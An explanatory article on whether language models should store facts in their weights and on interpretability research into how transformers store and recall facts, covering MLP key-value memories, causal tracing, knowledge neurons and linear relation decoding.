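# Whether language models should memorise facts: stored facts, general concepts and the attempts to separate them

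## The dispute over facts in model weights

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state a vast number of facts without looking anything up. A model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because training has stored that association in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. A particular piece of information that a model can state from its weights alone, without a document or tool, is called a parametric fact. The weights also hold more general knowledge, such as what a capital city is and that a country normally has one.

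Researchers disagree about whether a model's weights should store particular facts. A model could in principle hold only the general concept of a capital city and get "Paris" from a search engine when needed. *Digital Metabolism* (2026), which proposes a way of separating logic from facts, describes capacity as "squandered" on memorising that Paris is the capital of France. By contrast, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) write in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* that a network should learn addition as a rule instead of storing every possible sum, but probably does have to memorise the name of the French capital.

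### Why training produces both

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. The vector passed from layer to layer at each token position is called the hidden state. Every block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer, which works on one position at a time. In "The capital of France is", attention lets the hidden state at "is" reflect both "capital" and "France". Much of the model's factual information appears to be stored in the MLP layers.

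After the last block the model converts the final hidden state, h, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here W is a learned matrix with one row per token, b is a learned list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. During pretraining, the long first stage of training on very large amounts of text, the model makes such a prediction at every position. The training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

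Learning general patterns and learning particular facts both lower this penalty. Suppose, in round numbers, that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and 200 of them are names of capitals. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over all the tokens, so its penalty for "Paris" is about 16.6 bits. If it has learned only that the name of a capital must come next, it spreads its probability over those 200 names, and the penalty falls to about 7.6 bits. To remove the rest, the model has to link France to Paris. Training rewards both steps, and the formula has no separate term for either.

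Farné and colleagues built a small mathematical model in which most training labels follow a hidden rule, while a fraction ε are random and stand for facts. The learner isn't told which labels are random, so it can't tell facts from noise. The researchers test the learner on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the random labels it saw in training. A learner with enough spare capacity can do both, but in many of the simple learners they analysed, the setting that best recovers the rule also worsens recall of the facts. In a test on image data, deeper networks that learn their own representations largely avoided this trade-off. These settings are much simpler than a language model, but they give some reason to doubt that rules and facts must always compete.

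### Facts, concepts and passages learned by heart

Arguments about memorisation often fail to distinguish arbitrary facts from concepts. An arbitrary fact is one that nobody could work out from other facts or rules. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives birthdays as its example, since the data contain no pattern that predicts a stranger's date of birth. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes such a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, where the value does not follow from other known facts or from regularities in language. Researchers commonly write facts as knowledge triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A concept is a general pattern that applies to many cases, such as what it is to be a capital city.

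Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a training passage word for word. Researchers test for it by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the exact remainder. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) compared verbatim memorisation with learning facts. They generated documents about invented events, in styles ranging from news articles to blog posts, and mixed them into ordinary web text so that they made up 5% of the training data. They counted a fact as learned if the model could answer a question about an event that appeared only in those documents.

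The models learned facts and memorised passages under different conditions. Bare structured lists of the invented facts improved the models' answers least, and varied documents helped more. When the researchers raised the share of fictional text to half or more, the models appeared to go straight to reciting passages, with no observable period of generalising. Stopping a model from reciting its training text therefore does not necessarily remove the facts it learned from that text.

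The line between stored facts and general knowledge is still blurry. Even the capital of France is less arbitrary than it looks because, as Li notes, European capitals tend to be large cities. A model that stored only city populations could correctly guess Paris, but the same method would give Sydney for Australia instead of Canberra. Similarly, Li points out that general knowledge narrows a founding year to a range of perhaps 500 years, leaving about 9 bits that the model has to store. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a stored fact, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) acknowledges that a model may reach one through inference or an educated guess.

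Models also partly reconstruct the text they recite. According to earlier work that *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises, no single part of the network stores a whole memorised paragraph. Certain token sequences trigger parts of it, and the model's ordinary command of language fills the gaps. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes models piecing memories together from near-duplicate texts.

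### From achievement to burden

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure systematically the facts stored in model weights, and they regarded them as good news. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, they turned knowledge triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a model ranked the right word first. Their best model, BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters (weights), was right 74.5% of the time on one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", and 32.3% of the time over all 41 relations taken from Wikidata. The overall score was close to the 33.8% of a conventional system that extracted facts from sentences expressing them and had generous help in matching names.

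BERT-large did much worse on dates of birth, getting 1.4% right, slightly less than a baseline that gives everybody the same date. Its mistakes on other facts tended to be of the right kind. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for example, it rated Rome as likely as Florence, the correct answer, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might be relying on which words occur together, without understanding them. They still thought that language models might one day replace databases that people build from text, which would remove the need to design a schema or annotate examples.

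By 2024 some people in the field had come to see the ability to memorise facts as waste. In July of that year Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early days, complained that developers were requiring models to memorise the internet, and that the models did so, down to the SHA hashes (digital fingerprints) of common numbers. He thought nobody had done better because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text, and he expected that large models would have to help rewrite that text before small ones could learn from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a related ideal in Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". Its weights would never change, and its input would contain everything the user had read, written or said. He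 added that this was not yet possible.

Karpathy made the fullest version of the argument in October 2025, in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said pretraining does two unrelated things. It picks up knowledge, and it builds the internal circuits that let a model solve problems and learn from its input. "You don't need or want the knowledge," he said, and he thought it was "probably holding back" the networks. He wanted to keep what he calls the cognitive core, a model that can still solve problems but has lost most of the facts. He compared this to people, who memorise poorly and so have to look for general patterns. He thought that in 20 years a core of about a billion parameters might hold a productive conversation and look up whatever facts it lacked.

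Patel suggested that the core could be far smaller still, but Karpathy said a model would still need some knowledge, because if you look everything up, you "can't think in your head". He wanted models to keep a "basic curriculum" of facts and lose the esoteric ones. This was a practitioner's intuition, and he offered no experiment to support it.

### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint that stored facts are a defect combines four claims: that facts use up capacity, encourage shortcuts, are hard to update or remove, and lead to confident errors. Experiments can test each claim, and any one could be true even if the others are false.

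The argument about capacity is partly arithmetic. If a weight can hold only a few bits of factual information (Li cites estimates of 2 to 4), then storing a given number of arbitrary facts requires a minimum number of weights, however the model is trained. A standard model also uses all of its weights for every token. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, asks why a model sorting email should have to compute with the weights that store the order of the kings of England.

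*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters that scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 94.2 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on knowledge, it scored 70.2 against DeepSeek's 82.4. Xu and colleagues propose that verifiable reasoning can be compressed into a small core of parameters, while knowledge needs a broad set of them. Their result is good evidence for the claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show whether a model can reason without stored facts, because they started from an ordinary pretrained model that had already learned a great many.

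One concern is that a model will take a shortcut, reproducing what it has seen instead of working through the problem it has been given. Karpathy gave an example from nanochat, his small program for training chatbots. He had written his own routine for coordinating several processors, but coding assistants kept trying to replace it with the standard component that most published code uses. The anecdote supports the concern, though an assistant that had never seen the standard component might have been worse at the job in other ways. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from 31 models, using questions in which the prompt contradicts a stored fact. Larger models tended to stick with the memorised answer, and models in general tended to do so when the subject appeared often in training text. The pattern varied a good deal between model families, and rewording the question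 could change the outcome.

Stored facts also go out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* gives the example of the statement that Argentina's men are the football world champions, which was true from 2022 until the final of 2026 and false afterwards. Correcting this in a database means changing one entry. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which moves facts into an external store (a database or index outside the weights), argues that an ordinary model mixes facts with its representation of language, so developers struggle to trace a fact to its source, correct it or delete it.

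Memorising facts does not in itself cause confident errors, which concern facts that the model failed to learn reliably. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with some 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Their theory explains why arbitrary facts are so prone to such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues say the errors persist largely because tests give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better policy. A model that stored few facts would still need to detect which facts it lacks, as Karpathy's imagined core does.

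### The case for keeping facts

Defenders of memorising argue that some of it is unavoidable. English has a rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but no rule that turns "go" into "went". Farné and colleagues use this old example from linguistics to argue that a system which handles language well must store exceptions alongside rules. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites theoretical work that goes further, arguing that when data have a long tail (very many items that each appear only a few times), memorising the rare items may be necessary for good predictions on new cases.

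Another argument is that reasoning draws on facts. Goedecke likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts that it will work in its pure form. He observes that people learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples, and that those examples may be "load-bearing", so that a model stripped of them would lose the techniques too. Looking things up also requires some knowledge. A model has to recognise France as a country before it can search for its capital, and it needs some idea of what a plausible answer looks like to detect when the search returns nonsense.

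Storing facts in weights also has a practical advantage. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes knowledge in weights as quick to access and easy to recombine, but also lossy, fixed after training and difficult to audit. Kirchenbauer and colleagues remark that users almost always want a model to have learned facts in a form it can apply. Someone who asks why cats see well in the dark expects an answer, even if the explanation appeared only once in the model's training data, in an encyclopaedia article.

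How much of this counts as a defect depends on what the model is for. If a system should answer only from the documents in front of it, a remembered fact that contradicts them is a nuisance, and *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces names with placeholders in the training text. On a phone with no connection, a model can only answer closed-book (from its weights alone), so one without facts would be of little use for general questions. Most uses fall between these two, with search available but taking time and money. Karpathy's basic curriculum would presumably include Paris and leave out Conti's birthplace, but he did not say how a developer should decide the many cases in the middle.

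## How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

When a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", every transformer block adds to the hidden state at each position. If h is the hidden state at one position, a is the output of the attention layer there and m is the output of the MLP layer, the block computes

new h = h + a + m

What a layer writes at the position of "France" therefore stays available to later layers, unless other information obscures it. Attention can't use later positions, so the position of "France" can draw on "The capital of" but not on "is". Somewhere in the network, the model has to get from France to Paris, and the result has to reach "is", where the model makes its prediction.

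### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each one works as a memory that compares its input with stored patterns. Leaving out some learned offsets, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is the incoming vector, K and V are learned matrices of the same shape, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, and the row of V with the same number is its value. Multiplying x by a key gives one number, which is large when the input fits that key's pattern. The layer uses these numbers to weight the values and adds up the results:

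FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

Researchers call each such slot, with its key and its value, a neuron. (Attention layers also have "keys" and "values", but those are something else.)

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning. For example, one key responded to passages about television shows.

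The values were harder to interpret than the keys. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens, then compared the top-ranked token with the token that followed the corresponding key's strongest-activating example. In the upper layers the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers they almost never matched.

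A layer's prediction comes from a mixture of values, so these findings don't mean that each neuron holds one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it. Researchers still view MLP layers as memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these raw memories with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activity into readable features, and finds little difference in how readable they are.

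### A small associative memory, worked by hand

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how a matrix can store facts. Give each country a key of two numbers and each capital a value of three:

France = (1, 0), Japan = (0, 1)

Paris = (1, 0, 0), Tokyo = (0, 1, 0), Rome = (0, 0, 1)

To store a pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key. The result is a small matrix known as an outer product. Adding the outer products for both pairs gives the memory:

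W = Paris·Franceᵀ + Tokyo·Japanᵀ

The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying W by a country's key gives its capital. For France the result is (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the vector for Paris. It contains nothing of Tokyo's vector because the keys for France and Japan are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero.

Now add Italy. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so any key for Italy must overlap with the others. Take (0.8, 0.6), whose product with France's key is 0.8. Adding Rome·Italyᵀ changes the third row of W to (0.8, 0.6), and the memory now returns these scores:

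| Key | Paris | Tokyo | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Italy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The right capital still scores highest in every row, but by a smaller margin. If the surrounding text shifts the vector for France to (0.9, 0.4), Paris scores 0.9 and Rome 0.96, so the memory returns the wrong capital. This is called interference, and it gets worse as more facts share the same space.

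Real models use vectors with thousands of numbers, and very many such vectors can be almost perpendicular to one another. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) relies on this property to read facts out of a sum of outer products like the one above. The function f also lets an MLP layer separate keys that a plain matrix would mix together. If the layer subtracts 0.8 from every match and sets negative results to zero, the input for France activates its own key at 0.2 and leaves Italy's at zero.

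A full fact also needs a relation, since France has a currency and a president as well as a capital. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) defines an MLP layer as storing the triple (France, capital, Paris) if, when the layer receives the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital", its output matches the vector for "Paris" better than the vector for any other token. The paper builds such a layer by hand to make the mathematics tractable, and reports that pretrained MLP layers behave similarly on its recall task.

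Other researchers have begun to construct fact stores instead of searching for them in trained models. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe how to write facts directly into an MLP layer without training it. In the accompanying paper, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), a transformer used such layers with more than 99% accuracy, on a measure designed to rule out the possibility that its attention layers had memorised the facts instead. The researchers first had to alter the transformer, for example by removing the connections that carry the old hidden state forward. The work shows that MLP layers can store facts efficiently, but not whether ordinary training produces the same arrangement. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which constructs layers with the best possible capacity, leaves pretrained models to future work.

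### Causal tracing

The key-value view explains how an MLP layer could hold a fact, but a large model has dozens of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter when a model recalls a particular fact. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They run the model three times:

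1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one clean hidden state, at one position and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

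If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state carries information that the model needs. Meng and colleagues call the improvement the indirect effect:

IE = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

They repeat the third run for every position and layer and average over many facts. The test is more informative when the name has several tokens, like "Space Needle", because the name only becomes meaningful once the model has combined them. "France" is a single token, so restoring its first hidden state would remove all the noise.

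Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states in either of two places could recover much of that loss. One was, as expected, at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where the model is about to give its answer. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of MLP layers at that token, over a run of neighbouring layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same with attention layers recovered only 1.6.

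In a further test, they restored a clean state but held the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher ones worked about as well as before. This suggests that the lower states hold the subject's name, and that the middle MLP layers turn the name into something from which the model can get the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers each add stored properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also used this finding to build a method for editing facts.

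Causal tracing shows where information about the subject affects recall, but it doesn't directly identify the weights that store the fact, because a layer can be essential for processing the subject's name without containing anything about Seattle.

### From subject to answer in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the information moves through the model. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier ones, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the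 probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. From these and further tests, they proposed a three-step account of how the model recalls a fact.

The first is subject enrichment. As the hidden state at the subject's last token passes through the early layers, it collects information about the subject in general. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the state into a list of tokens, as if it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man" the list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". By the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

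Next, attention carries information about the relation to the last position. In the France prompt, the hidden state at "is" then encodes that the question is about a capital.

In the last step, attention at the final position uses this information to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. The state at "France" may by now encode many things about France, and the model has to select Paris. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output was the model's eventual answer. This happened for 68.2% of prompts, against 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the list for the subject, so attention did more than copy an answer already ranked first.

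Some facts seem to be stored in the attention layers. In about 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) already linked the subject to the answer. The account also does not cover every prompt, since roughly three in ten showed no clear extraction by attention. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading hidden states as lists of tokens is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

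Later work suggests that the last step is less like a single lookup. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), recall adds together the contributions of several independent mechanisms. For example, one part of the network might make anything connected with France a more likely answer and another might do the same for capitals in general, so that Paris becomes the most likely answer because both contribute to it. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) distinguish "value neurons", which contribute directly to the answer, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons, and look for both types in attention and MLP layers.

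### Knowledge neurons and their critics

A bolder claim is that a handful of neurons express each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for them in BERT-base, a model with 12 blocks and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. They gave it sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron by its influence on the right answer:

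Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. In effect, the method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and adds up the resulting changes in the probability. Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that scored highly for most rewordings of the same fact, to exclude those that respond to the phrasing.

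The researchers found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, and two for (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Changing the neurons picked by a control method, which chose the most active ones, had almost no effect, so the search did identify neurons that affect recall. The low average is weaker evidence than it looks that a fact depends on only a few neurons, because the researchers adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. A 29% fall in probability would also often leave the model's answer unchanged.

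In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The search located these neurons about as sharply as it located facts, and in the same top layers. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun but occurs more often with plural ones. Suppressing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

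They also repeated causal tracing on grammatical patterns and could not distinguish separate early and late sites. Many traces of ordinary facts lacked this separation too. They concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which they do not regard as knowledge. Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". A model can output a fact stored in its parameters without being able to infer everything that follows from it, and the experiments by Dai and colleagues show that certain neurons affect whether it outputs the fact. But the grammar result counts against any neat division between neurons that hold facts and those that hold general language ability.

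Niu and colleagues also note that Dai and colleagues place facts in the top layers, while Meng and colleagues place them in the middle layers. This conflict may arise partly because Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the gap where the model produces its answer, whereas the middle-layer result concerns the subject's last token.

### An attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain fact lookup at the level of individual neurons. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Names suit this purpose because a first name or surname alone reveals little about the sport, so the model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" to recall basketball.

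In the first stage, the team found that the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname, and that five MLP layers then turn the combination into a vector from which a simple linear formula can extract the sport. With nearly everything else removed, this small part of the network still identified the sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. The result fits the account of subject enrichment by early MLP layers.

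They then tested two explanations of what happens inside those five layers. The simpler one was that individual neurons recognise a full name in one step. A neuron can do this by computing ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1), which is positive only if both parts are present. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses a similar picture to explain the idea, with one MLP layer that first combines the two names and then retrieves "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In Pythia the evidence was against it:

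- Cutting the connections between the five layers made recall worse, so the layers were building on one another's work.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for other facts about him.
- Among neurons that contributed directly to the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to the full name, beyond what its two parts would give separately, arose in the neuron itself. Earlier layers had supplied the rest.

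The other explanation, "hash and lookup", addresses the interference problem from the worked example. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan by adding up the parts of their names must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The early layers might avoid this by scrambling each name into a code that overlaps little with any other, and the later layers might then match codes to sports. In that case, the sport should be unreadable in the early layers and then appear suddenly, but it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer. The early layers also responded more strongly to names of known athletes than to unknown combinations, although pure scrambling would treat them alike. The layers partly broke up the simple sum of the two names, so a weaker version of the idea could be true, but the team found no way to settle this.

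They did find one neuron in layer 5 that was clearly more active for baseball players. Replacing its activity with an average value raised the model's error on those players by about 70%. Even this neuron reacted to unrelated text, including the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" headings.

After six or seven person-months of full-time work, the team largely gave up on the neuron-level explanation. One obstacle was that networks use overlapping combinations of neurons to represent more features than they have neurons, much as the third country had to share two dimensions with the others. Another was that five layers with about 10,000 neurons each left a great many possible explanations for 1,500 facts.

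The team thought the deeper reason lay in the facts themselves. A network that solves a problem with a general rule may compute meaningful intermediate results that researchers can look for. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict which sport George Brett plays, so a lookup table for athletes needs no such steps, and training need not produce a tidy one. Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early layers as a closed box and studying how the rest of the model uses their output. Their failure suggests that arbitrary facts may be harder to trace through the weights than general procedures, but they studied only one kind of fact in one model, and their failure doesn't prove that there is nothing more to find.

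### Which findings hold on newer models

Most of this work, apart from that on Pythia, used models from 2021 or earlier. More recent studies also find that the subject's last token and the early and middle layers are important. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied causal tracing to LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the same MLP site as the earlier work. They also found it in two masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, with attention in both directions. The effect was weaker and more spread out in these models, but its location was the same. Ordinary left-to-right training therefore can't be the only cause of the pattern.

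Whether MLP layers matter more than attention is less certain. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models relied on early MLP layers, as expected, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect. Disabling those attention layers in a follow-up test had little effect, though a third, more forceful test supported the first result. Park and Jo also saw early attention contribute in the larger Qwen model, but less than the MLP layers. Qwen models seem to differ from GPT and LLaMA models, but it is unclear by how much.

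The idea that a fact has one location has held up least well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the hidden state for Merkel through only a few chosen layers. At the layers in between, they inserted states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

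For most facts, the necessary processing finished in the early to middle layers, as in the older account. It required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative route, longer and deeper in the network, that could produce the answer by itself. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, but the newer results suggest that models spread the work over several layers and have alternative routes. Hochman and colleagues tested whole layers, attention and MLP together, and a necessary layer may only prepare the subject for a later one. Their experiment therefore identifies the steps of recall more precisely than the place where the fact is stored.

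## How models represent general concepts, and how facts depend on them

Someone who has the concept of a capital city knows more than a list of 200 countries and their capitals. They can apply the concept to a country they have only just heard of, recognise the question when it is worded differently, and name the country when given its capital. Researchers look for a part of a language model's computation that does the same job for every country and can be separated from information about any one country. They have found such parts for many relations, but they have also found that a newly learned fact often stays tied to the wording in which it appeared during training.

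### One formula for many subjects

By the middle layers, the hidden state at "France" already holds a good deal of information about France, and later layers extract what the prompt asks for. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, investigated how complicated this extraction is. For many relations, they found that a linear formula could stand in for it:

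LRE(s) = βW·s + b

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. Here s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in an earlier layer, and the result approximates the model's final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which are the same for every subject.

The researchers computed W from the model by measuring how much each number in the final state changes when each number in s changes slightly, then averaging these slopes over eight example subjects. They set the vector b to the average of what remains after subtracting W·s from the model's real output. The slopes were too shallow, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant β greater than 1.

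To simplify greatly, suppose that the hidden state for a country such as France had four numbers, two for its capital and two for its language. The matrix for "capital of" would copy only the first two and the matrix for "language of" only the last two, so neither matrix would contain Paris or French.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula mainly on GPT-J, using 47 relations and only facts that the model already got right. In 48% of the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the full model for most new subjects. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method, including this one, matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The formula tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and the researchers suggest that a model can't encode such a large range of answers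 linearly in one layer.

The researchers also used the formula in reverse. GPT-J outputs "trumpet" as the instrument Miles Davis plays. They used W to calculate a change to the hidden state for Davis that should make the answer "guitar", then applied it and checked the output. The edits mostly worked on the same relations on which the formula predicted well (a correlation of 0.84), when the settings were chosen to suit the edits. This is evidence that the model uses the information that the formula extracts.

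The formula can recover a fact even when a misleading prompt makes the model give a false answer. If a prompt contains two statements that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J will nearly always complete a third with "Oslo". GPT-J ranked the true answer first on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, which covered many relations. When the researchers applied the relation's formula to the subject's hidden state, the true answer came first 54% of the time.

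However, a linear map can be just a list of facts, such as a sum of outer products linking countries to capitals. One comparison by Hernandez and colleagues counts against reading their maps this way. When they applied the method to the subject's initial vector, before any layer had added information, it matched the model much less often. Much of the information about a particular subject therefore seems to come from the enriched hidden state, and the matrix selects from it.

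The matrix may select a broader property than the relation's name suggests. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations. The map from a capital city to its country and the map from a food to its country extracted the same property, roughly "the country this belongs to". The maps worked on new relations only when these were close in meaning to the original ones.

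Recent work also suggests that how well a linear map fits a relation depends heavily on the stored facts. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) report that a map for capital cities in OLMo-3-7B agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and one for people's fathers only 7.5%. They placed each subject before the neutral words "is known for" and estimated which tokens its hidden state made more likely, without mentioning any relation. The higher a relation's answers ranked in this readout, the better its linear map worked, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. So "capital of" may look like a simple operation partly because capitals are prominent in what the model has stored about countries. Some scores are less meaningful than they look. When asked which university a person attended, the model answered with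 the token "University" for 54 of 91 people, which a map can reproduce without any information about the person.

### Adding "capital of" to a country

Researchers have known since the 2010s that relations between words can appear as directions in a vector space. In word2vec's word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar in GPT-2 Medium. They prompted it for the capital of Poland and, after every layer, converted the hidden state at the last position into a ranking of tokens. "Poland" reached the top first, and "Warsaw" replaced it after the MLP layer in block 19 added its output.

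Merullo and colleagues saved that output vector and tried it on other countries. They repeated the meaningless string "table mug free China" and cut it off just before "China", so that the model would predict "China". When they replaced the MLP outputs in blocks 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model predicted "Beijing". The string didn't mention capitals and the vector came from a question about Poland, so the vector seems to work as a general instruction to move from a country to its capital.

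The instruction is unreliable. In tests on 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the right capital from about 10th place to about 3rd on average, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and for Armenia it produced Vienna. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak links between rarely mentioned countries and their capitals, which would leave the general operation little to retrieve. The method worked only for one-to-one relations between subjects and objects.

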